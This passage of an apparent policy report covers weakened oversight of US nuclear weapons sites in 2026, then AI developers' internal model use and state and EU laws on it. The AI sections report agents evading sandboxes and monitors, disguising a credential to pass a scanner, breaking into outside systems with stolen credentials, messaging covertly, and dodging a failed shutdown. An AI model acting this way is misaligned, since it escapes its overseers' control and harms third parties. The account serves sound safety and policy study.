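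Two senior Democrats on the appropriations committees, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked DOE's acting inspector general on 20 November to investigate the changes. In their letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), they objected that the changes weakened safety protections and ended standardised reporting of incidents and injuries, and asked whether contractors had drafted any of the new wording. These are an opposition party's suspicions, which the inspector general had not yet tested.

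The Board could have offered a less partisan opinion, but DOE had not shown it many of the drafts. DOE had stopped using the system through which its own experts and the Board used to comment on proposed directives. If the Board may examine only the standards in force, as the March memorandum states, it cannot object to a weaker rule until contractors are working under it. In the 1950s, the AEC's staff had the same freedom to rewrite internal orders.

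### Fires at Los Alamos

On 15 June 2026 a fire broke out at the Los Alamos plutonium facility in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves that lets people handle dangerous material without touching or breathing it. Workers had been testing how to heat-treat a resin that held no nuclear material, and had left the furnace running unattended, as they were permitted to do. They came back to an odd smell, then saw smoke and flame, according to the Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026).

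The Board called the Los Alamos fire the fourth preventable glovebox fire there since 2023 (Horwath, 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). One started in November 2023 while workers were crushing old material. In March 2025, a saw blade threw sparks and caught fire during a job that had no specific fire hazard evaluation (American Nuclear Society, *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion*).

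Most of the facility's gloveboxes lack the automatic fire suppression that DOE's standards call for. In about 2017 the site's managers approved using other protections instead, based on detailed fire evaluations. Eleven days after the June fire, the resident inspectors reported that the site was changing glovebox operations without a proper evaluation.

The fires show that the Board's inspectors could still find out a lot, but that little happened as a result. They do not show that the Board's decline made the plants more dangerous. The gloveboxes lacked suppression systems long before 2025, and a GAO director told Malone that autumn that her office had seen no evidence of safety eroding while the Board was short of members. DOE's own oversight was also declining. The inspectors wrote that in May 2026 NNSA's Los Alamos office had about 75 per cent of its planned staff and expected to lose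 several more people, many of them involved in overseeing the contractor's safety.

### Fixed terms after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress gave Board members fixed terms partly to keep them independent. The Supreme Court weakened that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case concerned a law that let the President dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. The Court struck down that limit by six votes to three and expressly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

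The Court's reasoning depends on what an agency does. The Court's official summary describes the commission as having "vast rulemaking, enforcement, and adjudicatory powers". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the commission "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the President must therefore control it (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026)).

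The Board makes no rules, imposes no fines and decides no cases, so its members might argue that Congress could still protect them from removal. Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power". But Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) noted that his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, and neither much resembles a safety adviser inside the executive branch. The Board used to quote with pride an appeals court ruling that it was "decision-forcing", but that ruling would now weaken its members' argument. The NRC is in a worse position, because it issues licences and imposes penalties, much as the trade commission issues rules and brings cases.

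After *Slaughter*, a fixed term still sets the date on which a member must leave, but it may no longer guarantee that the member will serve until then. The Board, however, lost its members because they retired or reached the end of their terms and no president replaced them in time, not because of this change in the law. Even the old law could not have made a president nominate anyone.

### Weak design or lack of will?

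Much of this was a failure of political will. Two presidents of different parties let the Board fall below its quorum. In 2026 DOE returned to positions that Congress had rejected six years earlier, even though the law had since become clearer. Congress had responded with legislation in 2019. In the autumn of 2026 Kaptur and Murray were in the minority, so they could ask questions but could not compel DOE to change course.

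A regulator with licensing powers would have been exposed to the same pressure. Under an executive order, the NRC was revising its rules through 27 rulemakings. In July 2026 it proposed to drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds instead, according to a September letter from Kaptur and Murray to its chairman (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). DOE was considering dropping the principle too, but the NRC had to publish its proposal and reasons before changing the rule, whereas the Board was still waiting in July for DOE's draft, which it had requested for the previous December.

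Because the Board could only advise, the loss of will did much more damage. A licence applicant wants its regulator's seats filled and questions answered because it cannot proceed without approval. DOE lacked that reason because its work continues even when the Board cannot act. If DOE ignored the Board, the consequence was a critical report to Congress every six months, which is a serious penalty only if enough members of Congress act on it. Publicity had worked in the 1990s, when DOE needed billions of dollars and the public's trust. In 2026 the administration wanted faster production and fewer rules, so criticism for moving too fast was less embarrassing.

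The Board's access had the same weakness. Congress wrote an unusually strong right into the law, but the Board relied on the people it was reviewing to honour that right and had no quick way to make them. On 23 November 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

State regulators were in a stronger position than the board on hazardous waste, because the President does not appoint them and DOE needs their permits. On 4 December 2026, New Mexico's environment department moved to revoke a permit for storing hazardous waste at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a dispute over 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at Los Alamos that the state considers a significant risk (Montoya Bryan, in *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab*). DOE can contest the decision, but it has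 to respond.

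## 2025 to 2026: AI at work inside the companies that build it

AI developers eventually release many of their models, but their own staff use them first, often to help build the next one. Outsiders knew very little about this internal use until 2026, when OpenAI published detailed figures on it. Several companies also admitted that year that models they were developing or testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Much of the detail comes from OpenAI, so companies are hard to compare, and a company that publishes its failures will tend to look worse than one that does not.

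### Coding, experiments and the next model

Developers mostly use their newest models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. At OpenAI, agents write research code, monitor training runs and fix broken experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. Running time is a poor measure of useful work, but it grew quickly.

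Spending also rose quickly. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and each researcher in the top tenth used more than $7,000.

Agents also succeeded more often. OpenAI sorted its researchers' tasks by how long they would take a person, and success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty between January and July. Staff said agents were especially good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that used to hold advice sessions for researchers saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

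These are OpenAI's measurements of itself. It used another AI system to judge whether a task had succeeded, and it left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Staff still chose the research priorities, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It has also said the law should require companies to track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further at about the same time, calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

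### The case that danger begins before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need precautions long before anyone uses the finished product. Companies' safety policies at the time concentrated on testing a model before the public could use it. That approach makes sense for cars and toys, because the main danger is to the customer.

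Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research developed the argument that April. Between them, the two organisations gave four main reasons for concern:

- Weaker safeguards: a model inside the company may lack the restrictions that the developer adds for the public.
- Wider access: staff and other AI systems can use the model in ways that customers cannot, and the model may be able to reach the company's own systems.
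- Building the next model: a model with hidden goals of its own could sabotage research or pass its faults on to its successors.
- Theft and misuse: a criminal or foreign government could steal the model, or an employee could use it secretly for personal or ideological ends.

METR pointed out that once a trained model exists, someone can steal the file, even if the company has withdrawn the model from the public or stopped its staff from using it.

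Stix and colleagues also gave an economic reason to expect more internal use. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the leading company can use it to get further ahead and may prefer to keep its best system to itself. A rule that applies only when a model is released might then never apply to the most capable models.

Both organisations evaluate models for AI companies, so they had some professional interest in more scrutiny. They wrote mostly about future systems, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that little was publicly known about what companies did internally.

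The evidence from 2026 supports some of these concerns better than others. The models OpenAI's staff use can access its source code and internal messages, and agents do a growing share of its research. But OpenAI now applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to these models as to its public ones, so weaker safeguards are mainly a problem at the earlier research stage. The incidents companies disclosed mostly involved agents going too far in pursuit of an assigned task, rather than theft or misuse by an employee.

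### An unusually persistent model

One of these agents ran on an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. The public first heard of it in about May 2026, when OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the model had misbehaved during limited internal use.

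In one test, based on a public contest, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another task, the model disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner and openly explained that it was doing so.

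OpenAI stopped staff from using the model and built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

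The replay is only modest evidence of safety, because it covered only a few known failures. The GitHub post did no obvious damage, and six later record-setting entries in the contest used it. But the case for exempting internal AI use depends mainly on the idea that nothing leaves the company, and this post left it against OpenAI's instructions.

### Break-ins at other organisations

A much more serious case became public in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, mainly an internal research model that it did not plan to release. A group of agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials to look for information to help with their task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

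The agents had found a shared internal service that OpenAI used to fetch software. They left messages for one another there, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They also used the service to reach the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the service became unstable and stopped on 4 July and that OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot".

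Before the break-in, OpenAI focused its monitoring on staff use and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every other use of models with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The agents escaped during an evaluation, so a rule that covered only everyday staff use of models could have missed the most serious incident of the year.

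Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says the models escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says they did not technically escape, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news item posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

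Axios's distinction helps in fixing the fault, because leaving a door open is a different mistake from building a weak one. The distinction matters less to the organisations that the models hacked.

### The September pause

OpenAI tightened its controls in August. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and required monitoring wherever its more capable models used tools in training or tests. If staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert, they were supposed to pause the activity.

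On 20 September another research model got out while working on a training task that involved searching for information. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. TechSpot reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

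If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the staff took about five times as long as it allowed. The monitoring worked well, but the stopping seems to have gone wrong.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It abandoned the training run involved and planned to start again. In October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

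The model had limited internet access, and a few questions to a chatbot probably hurt nobody. What happened is worrying mainly because it came a month after the company strengthened its controls to prevent incidents like this.

### Internal use as a safety test

OpenAI does have a good argument for trying models internally first. No set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do in real work, so someone has to be the first to use it, and a small group of employees under close monitoring is a better choice than the general public. The persistent model showed behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. Because few people were using it, the company could withdraw it, turn the failures into new tests and strengthen the safeguards. A regulator that banned all internal use before full approval would lose this information.

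In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but thought it had treated only the symptoms. OpenAI's main remedy was to catch the model's attempts to get around restrictions, which were still occurring. He argued that repeated trials are useful if developers find and fix the underlying fault, but dangerous if they only patch each failure as it appears. The criticism is a little too harsh, because OpenAI also changed the model's training, though its own replay showed that the bad behaviour persisted.

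None of the disclosed incidents was a public disaster, as defenders of internal use can also point out, but some have affected people outside the companies. The Hugging Face break-in compromised accounts on four services. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, although OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Agents also found other people's access keys online and used them to get data from the US Census Bureau.

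The harm has been modest so far, and developers have learned a good deal from internal trials. But the argument is strongest for trials that are small, closely watched and easy to stop. By August 2026, agents were doing a large part of OpenAI's ordinary research, and that use is hard to describe as a trial.

### OpenAI's rules for its own models

OpenAI set out its current system in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

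| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, for ordinary work | The model's training, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Outside people and organisations | The model's training, filters and later investigation of misuse |

日本時事新聞 explains that when a model moves from research to staff use, it can reach the internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure, which the company describes as a large shift in risk. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easy it is to monitor. Some of the tests replay records of employees' real coding sessions. After the move, the company monitors everything the model does, looking particularly for attempts to send confidential data outside.

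For research, OpenAI has built a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor gives the order.

These precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work being monitored. A company competing with others will be tempted to save that money, and OpenAI's spending does not oblige its competitors to match it.

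Pausing a model may disrupt a company's research less than it appears to. After OpenAI restricted an upcoming model, Astra, on 7 August because of its possible hacking abilities, the computing power used by the Astra experiments it was tracking fell by 59 per cent in a week. But researchers moved to other models, and the increased use of those models made up about 85 per cent of the drop. This probably makes it easier for the company to pause a dangerous model, but it also means the pause does little to slow research as a whole.

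OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, keeps final decisions about safeguards inside the company. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management can accept or reject the advice. A committee of OpenAI's board of directors oversees these decisions. The Secretary of Energy, by contrast, had to give public reasons for rejecting advice from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

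OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for any model in development that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company plans to release it. Below that level, the framework's conditions apply mainly to deployment.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, like those for British nuclear sites, as something to work towards, but OpenAI, unlike AWE, assesses its own work.

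It is also somewhat unclear who does this work. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its duties among other teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the relevant research leaders reported to its head of safety. The two accounts agree on much of the new structure, and a reorganisation need not weaken the work.

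### How outsiders find out

Apart from what the law requires, outsiders mostly learn about internal AI use when a company decides to tell them. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the system card revealed it in April 2026. Outsiders could not have known about any risk to them during those weeks.

OpenAI now publishes reports of misbehaviour by its models. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the same group of leaders that advises on safeguards decides. The company says it also looks for incidents without waiting for reports. These rules are sensible and have led to some embarrassing disclosures. One report described an internal model that published a researcher's GitHub credential while trying to cheat on a mathematical task.

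Disclosure can still be slow. The Australian authorities did not hear about the June incident until September. Occasionally an outsider reports an incident before the company does. Transluce, a research organisation, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no sign that the attempt had affected its systems.

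The US government reviews some models under a voluntary arrangement with the companies. But Axios noted in August that nobody had published the details, so the public could not tell what the reviewers saw or whether they could object.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published its own findings. The AEC usually allowed much less openness after its accidents.

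Within weeks, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October the press was reporting that some sensitive material might have gone to an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). On 9 October OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out.

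The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni, who co-wrote the Apollo report, believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that how OpenAI had described the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

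ABC News reported both accounts, but OpenAI did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right. Both may be partly right. A company working on powerful models needs rules about confidential material, and employees can break those rules while trying to help an investigator. Even if the dismissals were justified, other staff may now be more cautious about talking to METR. An outside investigator depends heavily on these conversations, because documents rarely contain everything that worries the people who do the work.

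In November OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work inside the company on a more regular basis. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The published arrangements cover a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings.

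These assessors somewhat resemble the Board's resident inspectors at the weapons plants, and they know the technology well. But they are there because OpenAI invited them under a pilot scheme that it could decline to renew. The Board's inspectors have a legal right to be at the plants, yet NNSA still kept the Board's staff out of several meetings in 2026.

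## 2025 to 2026: What the law requires for internal AI use

OpenAI can stop inviting outside assessors whenever it likes, but it and its competitors have some legal duties. California's law on advanced AI has expressly covered internal use since January 2026, New York's will from January 2027, and the European Union's probably covers some of it. All three rely mainly on companies describing their own precautions. None requires a developer to get permission before its staff start using a new model.

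### California: a summary every three months

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

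A company can therefore come under the law without releasing anything, but the revenue test makes its duties depend partly on sales. A well-funded laboratory that kept its best model to itself and sold almost nothing would not count as large, so it would have to report serious incidents but would escape the main duties on internal use.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer need not publish a report on a new model until it releases it. For internal use, a large developer has three other duties:

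- It must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- The framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Whenever it assesses the catastrophic risk from its internal use, it must summarise the result for the state's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

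A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The company must also follow its own framework. It may change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If it breaks its own rules, fails to file a summary or makes a materially false statement about its risks, the state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This goes further than self-regulation because an outside official enforces the rules, although the company still writes most of them. The maximum fine per violation is also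 small, at less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue even for the smallest company that counts as large.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. It is doubtful that OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face break-in under this definition.

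The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. This secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a detailed account of a company's monitoring could help someone evade it. But the law also leaves the summaries out of the anonymised annual report on incidents that the state must publish.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It would probably not protect someone dismissed for sharing information with an outside evaluator such as METR. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

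The law also overrides recent local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A California city therefore cannot set its own rules on this, the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for genetic engineering in 1977.

### New York: a similar law with a stronger office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the law close to California's, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

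The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's definitions and also requires internal-use summaries, but it differs in several ways.

| Question | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a different schedule for the summaries? | Nobody; the developer sets it | The state office must agree |
| How soon must a developer report an incident? | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe one occurred |
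| Must large developers register? | No | Yes, and renew every two years |
| What is the largest penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Does the law protect whistleblowers? | Yes | No |
| May the office share the summaries with other agencies? | The law does not provide for it | Yes |

The registration rule resembles licensing in that no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only basic facts such as the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The law gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete statement, whereas the government can refuse to register a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax.

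The office's power to make rules may prove more important. It can consider extra reporting requirements, so it might ask for fuller information about internal use without a new law. Large developers will pay its costs, much as British nuclear sites pay for their regulator. The New York office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, when Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

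Registration under New York's RAISE Act opened on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It would not cover a model that stayed on computers in California and was used only by staff there.

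### Europe: can a company place a model on its own market?

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. They apply when a company places a model "on the market", which sounds like a release. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that the Act reaches most internal use too. Their argument has three steps:

1. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, and its definition of this includes supplying a system "for own use".
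2. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, concerns a company that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service. The model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
3. Staff seldom use a bare model. They connect it to code, tools and company computers, which makes it part of a system.

The second step is the weakest. Recitals guide how courts read a law but do not create duties by themselves. The same recital also excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an internal coding assistant fits this exclusion, but that would be hard to sustain at a company like OpenAI, where agents do much of the research behind the next commercial model. The reading also depends on the company putting the system into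 service in the EU, so it matters where staff use the model.

The Act has two exclusions for research. The first covers systems that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this exempts, for example, a model built to study how AI deceives people, but not one that speeds up work on a product. The second covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. On their reading, this exclusion ends when staff start relying on the model, but a company could describe a long period of ordinary use as testing.

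The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet the Act's requirements. Signatories agree to assess serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They must also report serious incidents even if the model never leaves the company.

The Code requires detailed reports on a model's abilities and test results only when the model goes on the market. For a model used only inside the company, regulators mainly receive its general safety framework. Signatories also define their own levels of acceptable risk, so a company could decide that internal use is low-risk and apply weaker safeguards to it.

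### Three gaps, tested against the texts

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that can leave internal AI use outside these laws: unclear scope, checks tied to a single point in time, and unequal information. They are right about all three, but some of the gaps are larger than others.

Neither American state's law defines "extensively", so a company could use a new model for weeks and maintain that the use was not yet extensive. But in California's text, the word applies only to the review that accompanies the decision to use a model. The duty to send summaries covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, however limited the use. The larger weakness is that the company decides, through its own framework, when to make an assessment. The European text is much less certain, because a company can dispute whether the duties apply at all.

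The second gap is that an internal model can change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. Each change might be too small to require disclosure under the company's criteria, even though together they make the system much more capable. The European Code partly addresses this because access to new tools can be a reason to update a report, but the company judges whether the change is material.

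Reports every three months are better than a single check before release, but they are slow for this industry. The six weeks in which only Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview could fall entirely between two reports.

The most serious gap is that officials know less than the company does. California's law requires summaries but not the test results behind them, and it gives officials no right to inspect the company or question its engineers. Commercial nuclear plants, by contrast, have NRC inspectors on site. The ban on false statements helps a little, but an official who sees only a summary is unlikely to notice that it is false.

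Kwon and Casper add that regulators may be unable to demand information because they do not know which companies to ask. This seems less of a problem at present. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts only about five frontier laboratories, and regulators know who the main developers are, though not what models they are running.

### What a useful risk report contains

An internal-use risk report is the developer's written account of these dangers and of its safeguards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published a guide to writing one that would suit California, New York and the EU. The guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, advises developers to write a report whenever they give their staff a substantially more capable or riskier model. This would deal with part of the timing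 problem, because a report would be due when staff get such a model instead of on a fixed date.

The report should describe the safeguards and the risk that remains, and argue that the model is safe to use. That makes it more like a British nuclear safety case than a list of test scores. The guide identifies two sources of threat, one of which is misuse by insiders, and three risk factors. Harm requires at least one threat and all three factors, so in principle a developer could make its case by showing convincingly that one factor is missing.

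The guide suggests indicators to report for each combination of threat and factor. Developers can generally keep the work manageable by concentrating on their most capable or most dangerous internal model. Maheshwari and colleagues would have developers send the indicators on insiders mainly to regulators in confidence, because publishing them might help a dishonest employee.

For an agent like OpenAI's persistent model, a convincing report would need to cover which systems the agent could reach, what it had done when blocked, how much misbehaviour the monitoring missed and how quickly staff could stop it. OpenAI has published some of this, but only after the events. The guide would help regulators ask better questions. Its main limitation is that the developer still writes the report, and the guide gives regulators no way to check it.

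### Government testers and unreleased models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body with no power to license or fine, also works by agreement. In 2024 the two governments' institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it.

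Government testers see some unreleased models, but the arrangements mostly cover models that are about to be released. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their models 30 days before public release, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports. Some people involved had wanted to make this compulsory. David Sacks, an influential adviser, secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter testing period, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

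If this order had applied to Mythos Preview, and the 30 days had counted back from its release to partners on 7 April, the government's access would have started on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. The 30-day period would never have started for a model that the company never planned to release.

These agreements are also hard for the public to track. The Commerce Department announced that companies would share unreleased models with the government, but the announcement later disappeared from its website, according to Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*.

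### Washington: proposals for release, promises for the rest

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would make DOE responsible for testing. The department could demand a developer's code, training data and the model itself. The bill would bar a developer that did not cooperate from deploying its model, but it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper point out that a company could refuse to cooperate and keep using the model internally without violating this ban.

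The companies' own proposals have a similar focus. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. Khan notes that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic answered eight days later with a stronger plan, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could stop or reverse a deployment. OpenAI also wants companies to report their progress towards AI that improves itself, which would give outsiders some information about internal use. But Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure that progress.

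OpenAI wants Congress to copy the main state requirements into federal law, which would then override (pre-empt) the state laws. At about the same time, two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Khan's main objection to OpenAI's plan is that if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had the staff and methods to replace them, companies would for a time answer to nobody. This is a serious risk because Congress could override the state laws in a single vote, years before a competent regulator was ready.

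The Trump administration has moved against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department set up a task force to do this in January 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that California's law could be challenged on free speech grounds because it makes companies disclose information they have traditionally kept private, such as risk assessments. California's law was still in force in the autumn, however, and New York was preparing to enforce its own.

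On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These subjects are relevant to internal use, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

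Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). While Clayton's group was working out how the government should deal with developers, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a rule on internal use that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

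### Asking a court to stop the work

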